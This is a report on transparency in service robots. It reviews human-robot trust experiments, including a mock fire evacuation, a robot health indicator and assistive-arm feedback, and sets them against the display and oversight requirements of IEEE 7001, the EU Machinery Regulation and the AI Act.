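Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people operate a robot whose automatic mode became less reliable for part of the run. These drops affected people's trust and when and how often they switched modes, but trust depended more on people's own actions than on the robot's performance. A nurse who loaded the robot correctly might therefore trust it more than its performance justifies.

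In a follow-up study, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) showed participants the robot's confidence during the run. This changed how participants divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of how much they trusted it. Information can therefore affect use without first affecting trust. For example, a nurse can act sensibly on "Likely to arrive by 14:10" or "Unlikely to reach Ward 4", whatever their opinion of robots.

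Explanations can also protect trust when a robot does something unexpected. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (*The Journey or the Destination*, 2024) studied 82 people working with a robot that departed from the agreed plan. When the robot explained the change, trust stayed stable and workload did not rise, whether the result was better or worse than planned. Stable trust is useful if the robot had a good reason for the change, such as a broken lift, but the same explanation may also lead people to keep trusting a robot when they shouldn't, such as when its navigation keeps failing.

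### Following a robot that has already failed

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a mock fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study in which Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them its purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" that led each volunteer to a meeting room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

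In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed it even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers may have had other reasons to follow the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered: they may have felt no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to finish the study. Students may also trust technology more than most people do.

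In a simulated evacuation on a screen, far fewer people followed a robot that had made mistakes. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had a robot lead online participants to a meeting room by a roundabout route. When an emergency began, the robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated people ran the other. The researchers varied what the robot said, with about 60 people for each message, and took the figure for a silent robot from an earlier experiment:

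| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow it | 22% |
| "...because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "...because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "...because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than silence. The rise to 25% for an empty reason may be due to chance, though it would fit older research in which people complied with requests that only sounded as if they gave a reason. The most persuasive message is more worrying because both exits were equally far away, so the robot's claim gave people no real reason to choose its exit over the crowd's. The experiment measured persuasion, and a false message might have worked just as well.

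The two studies found very different rates (12% and 100%) of people following a robot that had failed and then offered no reason. One used a real robot and real smoke, and the other showed a crowd running the opposite way on a screen, so neither rate applies to robots in general. Wagner, who worked on both studies, still concludes in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) that people tend to rely on robots when they should not.

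The finding that only errors during the emergency put people off suggests that a visitor who saw a guide robot get lost ten minutes earlier may still follow it when the alarm sounds. If its navigation has failed, the robot should stop pointing and show "Not working. Follow the exit signs." on its display, because the visitor would not see a fault record on a service page in time.

### What reviews of many experiments found

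*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews the 17 experiments published up to January 2021 that met its criteria. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload, at least when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals. But results varied with the task, the kind of system and how well the display integrated the extra information.

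A meta-analysis, which statistically combines effect sizes, was less encouraging. In *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (2023), Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves it on average. Transparency may not improve performance, or the benefit may be too inconsistent to show up in ten studies. A review that looks at the direction of each result can find a promising trend in much the same evidence.

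The results are inconsistent partly because "more transparency" can mean very different things. A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, describes one study in which people found a system more usable when it showed its reasoning and uncertainty, and another in which adding information about uncertainty made the system seem less usable. The highest level of transparency did not always give the best outcome.

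The reviews also may not apply well to a ward. About half of the 17 experiments were military, many of them about drones, and only one was in robotics. Their participants were operators whose job was to watch a display, but a nurse is usually looking after patients.

### A health bar for remote operators

Three smaller studies come closer to everyday robot use. In the first, *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) borrowed the health bar from video games. Eight people operated a simulated robot in a search-and-rescue setting, once with the bar and once without. They could let the robot drive itself or steer it with a joystick. While operating it, they also had to judge whether pairs of shapes on a second screen were the same. The bar combined the effects of problems such as rough ground and sensor noise into one number from 0 to 1. It was green above 0.7, amber between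 0.5 and 0.7, and red below 0.5.

| | With bar | Without bar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "unhealthy" time (below 0.7) under manual control | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| Share of the run in which the robot was unhealthy | 61.9% | 78.0% |
| Correct answers on the shapes | 90.1% | 94.6% |

The bar led operators to steer an unhealthy robot themselves more of the time and made them less accurate on the shapes. Both differences were statistically significant. The robot also spent less time in poor health, but that difference could be due to chance. Completion times were almost identical.

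Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the bar gave operators one more place to look. Operators did not report a higher workload with the bar on a standard questionnaire, and one said that without it "I had to actively use my brain" to notice when the robot needed help. The bar may have made the robot feel easier to monitor while still taking attention from the other task.

The experiment can't show whether the operators were right to take over, because it did not measure whether the robot would have failed without them. Operators also drove in a different arena in each condition, so part of the difference may come from the terrain. The paper's text contradicts its results table on whether the bar increased manual control over the whole run. The study had only eight participants, and the researchers stress that it is a pilot study.

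Before hearing an explanation, one participant thought the number on the display was a countdown in seconds. Three felt the colours sometimes did not match the robot's condition. One found red and green helpful but did not know what to do when the bar was amber. A hospital's control room could add an instruction to each colour, such as "Watch this robot" for amber and "Take over now" for red.

### Older adults and a table-setting robot

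In the second study, *Improving the interaction of Older Adults with Socially Assistive Robots* (Olatunji, Markfeld and colleagues, 2021), 14 people aged 62 to 82 used a robot arm that set a table with a plate, a cup, a fork and a knife. For seven of them, the robot did the whole job by itself. For the other seven, it asked which item to bring and waited for an answer each time. Everyone could start and stop the robot with a button. Each person tried one screen that stated what the robot was doing ("bringing a plate") and another that also gave the reason ("since you asked me").

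Sessions took longer at the lower autonomy level, averaging 239 seconds when people chose each item and 159 when the robot worked alone. People who chose each item were also active for 31 seconds instead of 2, and they looked at both the robot and the screen for longer. The amount of information had little effect by itself, but its effect on several measures, such as how long people looked at the robot, depended on the autonomy level.

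Olatunji and colleagues observed that people seemed to want less information when they were directing the robot and more when it worked alone. That makes sense, because someone who has just asked for a plate learns nothing from "I'm bringing the plate since you asked me." If the robot decides on its own to bring the plate, the person may not know why. The evidence for this preference is weak, however, because the study had only seven people at each autonomy level, all of them healthy enough to travel to the laboratory.

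The study also shows that taking longer over a task can be better for the user. The extra 80 seconds would count as poor performance in a warehouse, but an older person may want to keep setting the table, and staying active may help them keep the skill. A display that encourages people to sit back and watch could undermine that benefit. A home robot could therefore offer both autonomy levels and explain mainly the choices it makes itself.

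### Sight or sound, sparse or rich

In the third study, a person and a robot controlled the same arm at the same time. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, used a robot that guesses which object the person wants from their joystick movements and its camera, then helps to move towards it. It blends the two movements:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the user's movement, u_r is the robot's, and α rises from 0 towards 1 as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the user pushes the arm left at 10 cm/s to reach a bottle, but the robot guesses she wants a cup and tries to move right at the same speed. If α is 0.7, the arm moves right at 4 cm/s (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10). Without feedback, she has to work out from this movement that the robot has guessed wrong.

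Twenty-five people tried four kinds of feedback, as well as the robot without feedback and a joystick with no help from the robot:

- **Sparse visual:** a box on a screen around the object the robot had guessed
- **Rich visual:** boxes around all the objects, with names, colours and confidence scores
- **Sparse spoken:** the object's name, whenever the guess changed
- **Rich spoken:** the name and confidence score of every likely object

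Participants did two tasks: putting bottles and condiments on shelves, and sorting recycling on a cluttered table. In both, all four kinds of feedback made the robot's guess match the person's goal more of the time and change less often. The four kinds did not differ significantly, so showing the robot's current guess was enough.

Trust followed a different pattern. Compared with the robot without feedback, only the sparse visual version raised it significantly, and only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. The other versions improved coordination without a reliable gain in trust. Preferences depended on the task too:

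| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Robot's help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Joystick only | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving but "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" while sorting. Another found the rich spoken version so distracting that they could not concentrate. A few preferred short spoken updates, which let them keep their eyes on the objects.

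The participants came from a university campus and were 28 years old on average. People with limited movement, who might use such an arm every day, could need different feedback. They would also have months to learn the feedback, and might stop needing some of it.

### When information makes things worse

Too much information can overload people. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* points out that an explanation can reduce workload by saving people from guessing the cause of a problem, but that an overly long one can increase workload. In the evacuation simulation, a long explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and delayed escape by about 7.5 seconds. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations written by language models can be wordy enough to disrupt a conversation, especially in a group.

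But people also make mistakes when they have too little to do. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes an inverted U, in which people perform best at a moderate workload and make more errors when bored or overloaded. The amount of information that suits a dispatcher on a quiet night may therefore be too much during the morning rush.

Even one short message can cause false reassurance. If a robot displays "No problems detected" without adding that it has not checked the packet, a nurse may not check the packet either.

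People can also come to rely on the display instead of watching the robot. In the health bar study, novices reported responding to the colours more than experienced operators did. If a bar stays green because its software cannot detect a problem, a novice may ignore a camera picture that shows the robot tilting. Displays that include a live picture should therefore keep it large, and operators' training should include cases where the picture correctly contradicts the indicator.

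To try to reduce overload and alarm fatigue, designers often show detail only on request. This suits a technician better than an operator in the middle of a task, and participants in the health bar study advised against adding a drop-down menu to the bar.

The second answer is to alert people only when they can act. The confusion over amber supports this, since a warning people cannot act on mostly worries them. But a nurse who hears nothing for weeks may stop thinking about the robot and respond slowly when it needs her. A quiet status display that she passes several times a day could help, as long as it does not require a response.

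### What short experiments can miss

Rare failures are hard to study in a laboratory. If 2% of a hospital robot's missions have a fault, as in Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, a nurse who receives five deliveries a day will see a fault about once every ten days. An hour-long experiment at that rate would usually contain no faults, so researchers make their robots fail much more often. Wang and colleagues' faulty scout was wrong one time in six, and the robot in Tabatabaei and colleagues' study failed in half of its puzzles. People who see so many failures stay alert. Complacency, in which people stop checking a system that nearly always works, may take months to develop.

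Short trials also exaggerate the effects of novelty and inexperience. Lyons advises caution with studies of novices who use a robot briefly, because people who understand the robot deeply may view it and rely on it quite differently. Trained staff may need fewer explanations, or they may make better use of detailed ones, as experienced operators in the health bar study hoped to do.

Questionnaires given after a trial can miss changes in trust during it. In the 2013 study by Desai and colleagues, people lost trust when the robot became unreliable early in the run, but questionnaires at the end did not show the loss. "Trust" can also mean different things. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), making a robot more predictable affected people's trust in its performance but had no significant effect on their moral trust in it, while explanations affected both. Wortham and Theodorou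 write in *Robot transparency, trust and utility* (2017) that the effects of transparency depend on the robot's purpose, so a result from a military scout may not hold for a companion robot.

A hospital could measure reliance more directly from its own records. For each delivery, it would need to record whether the nurse waited or sent a porter, and whether the robot arrived on time. Suppose 20 of 400 deliveries are late, and nurses send a porter for 5 of those 20. After the hospital introduces a new display, they send one for 14 of a similar 20. The change is an improvement, provided nurses do not also start sending porters for deliveries that would have arrived on time. The robot should complete the trip even if a porter has gone, so that the hospital can tell whether the porter was necessary.

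### What oversight needs besides information

Oversight means a person can notice a problem and change what the robot does. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as a system becomes more reliable. Better displays may ease this problem, but a supervisor also needs time, authority and a working control.

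A robot that needs a person's judgement should slow down or stop before it alerts the operator. Suppose a remote operator takes 4 seconds to notice an alert, 6 to understand it and 5 to connect. A robot moving at 1 m/s will travel 15 m before she can steer it. If she oversees ten robots and must first spend three minutes helping another one, it could travel nearly 200 m.

A nurse who sees that a robot is about to block an emergency team may still hesitate to stop it if she thinks only technicians are allowed to, or that she will be blamed for a late delivery. Who gets the blame depends partly on how autonomous the robot seems. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) reports an experiment, inspired by observations of a hospital delivery robot, that varied the robot's autonomy and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and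 blame, and gave themselves and other participants less. When it explained itself, they blamed other participants less but did not blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

In a later study that NC State describes, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan found that people usually blamed the robot for an error if they had been told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. That blame may be misplaced if the supervisor ignored repeated warnings, or if the hospital gave one supervisor too many robots to watch. Supervisors could also feel less responsible for a robot that seems to run itself, although these studies did not test whether they supervise it less carefully. A hospital should therefore name the person responsible for each robot on each shift, and make clear that nobody will be punished for stopping a robot in good faith.

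The older adults in the table-setting study could stop the robot with a button at any time. A stop button in a phone app, however, is useless to a bystander, or when the network is down. The robot needs a physical stop control that works without a phone or network, and staff should test it regularly. For remote stops, the display should distinguish "Stop requested" from "Stopped". If "Stop requested" stays on the screen for more than a second or two, the operator knows that the command may not have arrived and can phone someone on the ward to press the physical button.

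## What standards and laws require

Most of the displays described so far are optional. European law will soon require some robots to tell their operators what the robot is about to do and to warn of faults that could hurt someone. But neither the main transparency standard nor the main European laws require a robot to show a nurse or a patient all four items: autonomy level, battery, errors and task plan.

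### IEEE 7001: five groups, each with its own scale

IEEE 7001-2021 is the final version of the standard that Winfield and colleagues helped draft. The engineering organisation IEEE published it in March 2022 and lets anyone read it for free, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. The standard is voluntary and covers any autonomous system that could cause harm, from care robots to chatbots.

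The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the five groups it serves: users, the wider public, the people who certify a system, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal cases. Each group has a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5. An assessor decides, yes or no, whether the feature required for a level is present.

Winfield and colleagues summarised the user levels for robots in 2021. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote fuller wording from an August 2021 draft and report that the parts they used did not change significantly in the final standard.

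| User level | Working group's summary for robots | August 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity |
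| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of what it does in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The two versions agree except at level 5, which the summary left open. None of the first four levels requires a live display of mode, battery, errors or plan, so a robot that answers every "why" question could still run out of charge without warning. Level 5 comes closest, since a continuous explanation of the robot's behaviour would normally include what it is doing, but the wording doesn't mention the battery.

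The user levels are also not cumulative, so a maker can provide level 3 without level 1. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. A robot that came with only a decent manual would therefore comply. A hospital learns very little from the phrase "complies with IEEE 7001" in a brochure, and Winfield and colleagues themselves call such a bare statement misleading. A buyer should ask for the level reached for each group and the evidence for it.

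### The hospital vacuum cleaner

Makers can use the standard to assess an existing robot or, before building a new one, to specify the levels it should reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate an assessment with an imaginary robot teddy bear, which gets level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up.

Their example of a specification is closer to a hospital delivery robot. An imaginary company, nextVac, makes vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes. It chooses these levels:

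| Group | Level | What nextVac plans to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A full manual and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing, visible cues to where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, an account of how the company tested the design, and a simulation |
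| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails |

nextVac's lights and sounds are the only live status information in the plan, which sensibly lists them under the general public, because a patient in the corridor has no manual. But level 1 for the public requires only that people can recognise the robot as an autonomous system and that it identifies itself. The teddy bear reached the same level by announcing that it was a robot. nextVac's lights go beyond this requirement, so another maker could leave them out and claim the same score.

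nextVac decides against "why" and "what if" functions because its robot has only a few behaviours, which the lights and sounds will indicate. That may be too optimistic, since people in the museum study could not tell a fault from a blocked path by the robot's light. A nurse who finds the cleaner across a doorway needs to know why it stopped more than she needs an online guide.

The requirement to identify the robot as autonomous is also poorly suited to remote operation. If NEO introduced itself as an autonomous robot while a 1X employee was moving its hands, it would meet the wording of the requirement but mislead the visitor. The standard's definition of transparency, which requires honesty, should rule this out, but a maker who works through the levels one by one could overlook that definition.

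### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

Manufacturers must meet the safety requirements in Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, to sell a machine in the EU. These requirements apply to most service robots used at work.

The requirement closest to showing a task plan is in a section on ergonomics. Where relevant, makers must adapt certain machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". Those are two of the three levels in Chen and colleagues' model of transparency, so a progress bar alone would not meet the requirement.

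The requirement covers only machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work at varying levels of autonomy. A delivery robot with a fixed list of steps probably falls outside it, and it is unclear whether the requirement covers a robot whose AI model learned during training but no longer changes in use. The information is for operators, who include people who run, clean, move or repair the machine, so a nurse who loads the robot may well count, but a patient walking past does not. Communicating plans is one of several principles for reducing the operator's stress and fatigue, so a maker could argue that a simple robot doesn't need to do it.

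Other parts of Annex III cover the remaining items, but only as far as safety requires:

- **Operating mode:** If a machine's modes call for different protective measures or procedures, it needs a selector whose positions are clearly identifiable, or another method that limits some functions to certain operators.
- **Battery:** Machines need whatever indicators safe operation requires, and the operator must be able to read them from the control position. The rule on automatic charging deals with hazards such as hitting someone on the way to the charger, and does not mention showing the charge.
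- **Errors:** If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a suitable warning by sound or light.

The regulation also warns against giving operators so much information that it overloads them, which fits the experiments on workload.

The law protects people much better from a dangerous robot than from one that fails to do its job without warning. The rule on fault warnings applies only when the machine puts someone in danger. If the hospital robot's brakes failed on a ramp, it would have to sound an alarm or flash a light. If a jammed wheel stopped it in a wide corridor with medication on board, the rule would not apply, even though a patient might miss a dose.

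If an operator cannot check that the danger zone is empty, and the machine can still start with someone in it, the regulation normally requires a signal before it starts that gives people time to get clear. For mobile machines, this requirement applies only to reversing. A cleaning robot like the one at the airport could therefore drive forward into a mother's path without a warning signal, provided it met the separate requirements for detecting people and avoiding harm. A remote-controlled machine that could hit or crush someone must either signal its movements or protect people in another way, so its maker can use good sensors instead of a light.

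### Supervisors and remote drivers

The regulation sets separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can perform their essential safety functions without an operator constantly involved. Where relevant, such a machine needs a "supervisory function", a remote link through which a supervisor receives information and can give a few orders. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time.

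The regulation sets its most demanding requirements for the supervisor's display. The display must give "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or imminent, that need intervention. In a busy corridor, a map that shows where the robot was 30 seconds ago would probably not meet that standard.

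The machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is not active. This could significantly affect VDA 5050 robots, which keep driving along their released route when they lose contact. A maker would have to show that the function still counts as active while contact is lost, or make the robot stop.

The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see it and its surroundings, directly or through cameras. Someone who steers a robot through a kitchen or picks up a cup with its gripper is doing more than a supervisor is allowed to do. The regulation counts a person who guides a machine by remote control as a driver. Separate rules require remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part fails, or if an expected confirmation signal does not arrive in time.

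A robot that drives itself but sometimes hands control to an operator may switch between two sets of rules several times a day. The regulation makes both modes safer, but it does not require the robot to show people nearby which mode it is in.

The regulation also requires makers of self-evolving machines to enable recording of the safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems, and to keep the data for a year. These records are less useful in a dispute than an independent event recorder, because the regulation provides for them only so that a maker can prove compliance when a national authority asks. An injured patient would need another legal route to obtain them.

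### Home robots may fall outside it

The European Union's Machinery Regulation does not apply to household appliances for domestic use that are covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. This exclusion clearly includes a home robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. The same vacuum designed for a hospital would come under the regulation, so a manufacturer such as nextVac could not simply relabel its home model for hospital use.

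A humanoid that does housework is harder to classify. Its maker could call it a household appliance because it loads dishwashers and folds laundry, but an authority might decide that a walking machine with two arms is too different from ordinary appliances to count as one. The classification determines whether the passage on planned actions applies. It would help buyers if the European Commission settled the question before these robots become common.

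### When the regulation applies

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Industry groups tried to delay parts of it. The *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (September 2025) warned that companies and authorities might interpret some of the new requirements differently. IBF Solutions reports that the groups wanted at least 24 more months for the AI provisions. A second appeal, CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (January 2026), focused on cybersecurity.

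The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to its AI rules adopted in July 2026, did not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a later document from the Northern Ireland Assembly both give that date as 20 January 2027. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland. The package delayed a further set of AI requirements, which will be added to the regulation by August 2028.

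EUROGIP notes that harmonised standards on AI under the regulation, which would give makers an accepted way to prove compliance, are not yet available. There is also no agreed test for whether a robot communicates its plans "in a comprehensible manner". A maker could borrow a method from the experiments by showing the message to people who have never seen the robot and asking them what it will do next.

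### The AI Act: which robots, and when

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires makers to design such systems so that deployers, the organisations or professionals who use them, can interpret their output, and to supply instructions that cover their limits. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor the system, notice malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. A family with a robot at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal use.

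A robot's AI usually becomes high-risk by performing a safety function in a product that an outside body must assess. EUROGIP's examples are an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people. The July 2026 changes clarify that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it is used only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency and has no bearing on safety. A language model that only announces arrival times would probably escape the strict rules, but it would probably fall under them if it were used to determine whether the path was clear.

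For robots that count as machinery, the European Union has moved these rules out of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Which rules a robot faces now depends on what it is and what its AI does:

| Robot | Rules on information and oversight | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot that relies on learned software to avoid people | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
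| Robot that is a medical device, with high-risk AI | AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
| Companion robot that reads emotions from faces or voices | AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Reception robot that chats with visitors | AI Act, Article 50: disclose that it is an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Floor cleaner with a conventional safety scanner and no chat function | None of these, only the ordinary machinery rules | 20 January 2027 |

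The Commission's new machinery requirements have to reflect Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act, as well as its rules on logs and on reporting serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 26, so a hospital's duty to give its robot supervisors enough training and authority may depend on general workplace safety law. The evidence on oversight suggests that better displays achieve little without that training and authority.

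Under the AI Act, old designs could also stay on sale for years. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A hospital buying a robot in 2029 would benefit from asking when the model first went on the market.

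### Disclosing the AI but not the operator

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule applies to chatbots and to robots that talk. A maker may argue that this is already obvious when the system is a robot with wheels and a screen.

In NEO's case, a visitor who thinks she is alone with a machine needs to know that a person is watching. Article 50 covers only the opposite case, in which someone thinks they are dealing with a person. EU data protection law partly covers the visitor's case, since a company that collects pictures of people normally has to inform them. But a privacy notice in the owner's app may never reach a guest, and the law does not prescribe a signal on the robot.

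The amended AI Act may leave a second gap, because it exempts high-risk AI in machinery from nearly all its articles, including the disclosure rule in Article 50. If a robot has one AI system for talking and another for avoiding people, the rule should still cover the first. If a single model does both, the maker could argue that the rule no longer applies, which would be an odd and probably unintended result.

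### Safety standards, humanoids and street robots

ISO 13482:2014 is the international safety standard for personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. In North America, UL 3300 covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. Both standards are mainly about preventing injury. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous systems, describes ISO's robot safety standards as assessing collision forces, emergency stops and limits on movement. They do not assess whether a system can recognise the limits of its authority or handle an ambiguous instruction.

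A safety certificate is weak evidence that staff will understand a robot, because a robot can pass every collision test and still leave a nurse guessing why it has stopped. Hospital buyers need to ask which indicators the laboratory checked and whether anyone tested them on people.

Standards for humanoids are at an earlier stage. ISO has a draft for balancing robots, and IEEE has projects on benchmarks for AI agents, robot agility and how to evaluate AI that controls a body. According to *ARC*, none of the IEEE projects yet produces a certificate for a robot's capabilities in real use. *ARC* promotes its own certification scheme, which is a reason to stress the gap, but a buyer looking for such a certificate today would still have trouble finding one.

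China's most recent initiative on home humanoids concerns the ethics of robots sold as emotional companions. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that two industry bodies issued it in July 2026, urging companies to practise "technology for good". The appeal creates no binding display requirement. Its timing had much to do with UBTech's new U1 series, which had more than 13,000 advance orders. UBTech advertises that the robot can recognise over 20 emotions, so a version sold in the EU could face the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027.

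Public concern about the U1 included its battery life of two to four hours, which UBTech called normal for full-size humanoids. The robot may need charging before the end of an evening, so a clear battery display is important for its owner.

Delivery robots on pavements also have to follow traffic rules, which vary by place. US state laws typically require the robot to display an identifying number and its operator's contact details, and to have brakes, as well as lights if it works after dark. The contact details let a pedestrian report a robot stuck on a crossing, but they don't show whether it is about to move.

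### The four items compared

The table shows how far IEEE 7001 and the two European laws cover each item. "Implied" means the text does not name the item, but complying without it would be hard in at least some cases.

| Rule and recipient | Autonomy level | Battery | Errors | Task plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001, users (voluntary) | Absent | Absent | Implied at level 3, if the user asks why the robot stopped | Implied at level 5 |
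| Machinery Regulation, operators | Required at the mode selector, if modes need different precautions | Implied, if safe operation depends on it | Required, if a fault in an unsupervised machine endangers people | Required for self-evolving machines, where relevant |
| Machinery Regulation, remote supervisors | Implied | Implied | Required for situations that need intervention | Implied |
| Machinery Regulation, bystanders | Absent | Absent | Required, if a fault in an unsupervised machine endangers people | Absent |
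| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, deployers of high-risk systems | Implied | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| AI Act, Article 50, people who interact with the AI | Absent, apart from the fact that it is an AI | Absent | Absent | Absent |

No law or standard explicitly requires service robots to show their battery state. The case for requiring an indicator under the Machinery Regulation is strongest for a balancing robot that falls when its power fails, because its charge affects safety. When a wheeled robot runs out of charge, the law usually treats this as an inconvenience, even if the robot is carrying urgent medication. VDA 5050 has fields for autonomy level, battery, errors and task plan, but it is voluntary, and the data goes to fleet software.

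### Should the law require more?

The case for binding rules is strongest for bystanders. A hospital can refuse to buy a robot with a poor display, and an owner can return one, but a patient or dinner guest has no contract and has to deal with whatever robot they encounter. Makers also have little reason to agree on signals by themselves, and no single company can decide what a blue light means on other companies' robots.

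Voluntary standards have had limited influence on designers. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. Of the 36 who answered the question, 30 agreed that transparency for users was important. But only 10 of the 40 said they were likely to provide IEEE 7001's level 2, 3 or 5, and 14 said they were likely to provide level 4. Eighteen of the 22 interviewees did not use standards when designing what users see, and several were not sure what a standard was. The study took place in late 2021, before the final version of IEEE 7001 came out. Its two test cases were video moderation and credit scoring, so robot makers might respond differently.

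The same interviews also support leaving the design to makers. Of the 22 people interviewed, only four thought the level they were shown suited the case, eleven thought it did under certain conditions, and seven thought it did not. One asked of the "why" function, "what does that system look like?" A similarly general law could produce a lot of paperwork and few useful screens. A precise law could be worse, because it might require every robot to show a list of remaining steps, even if it has no such list.

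Requiring robots to display information can also do harm. In the health bar study, a status indicator drew operators' attention away from their other task. Winfield and colleagues warn that explanations can make people overconfident in a system, and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, as it would if every delivery robot had to display its full task in the corridor.

It makes sense for the law to require makers to convey a few facts, but let them decide how. Anyone near a robot should be able to find out whether a person is controlling it or watching through it, whether it is about to move, and whom to call if it is stuck. Makers could use a light, a voice or a printed label, as long as they tested it on people who had never seen the robot. The exception is the sign for a remote operator, which works best if it is the same on every robot, so that guests don't have to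 learn a new colour code in each house they visit.
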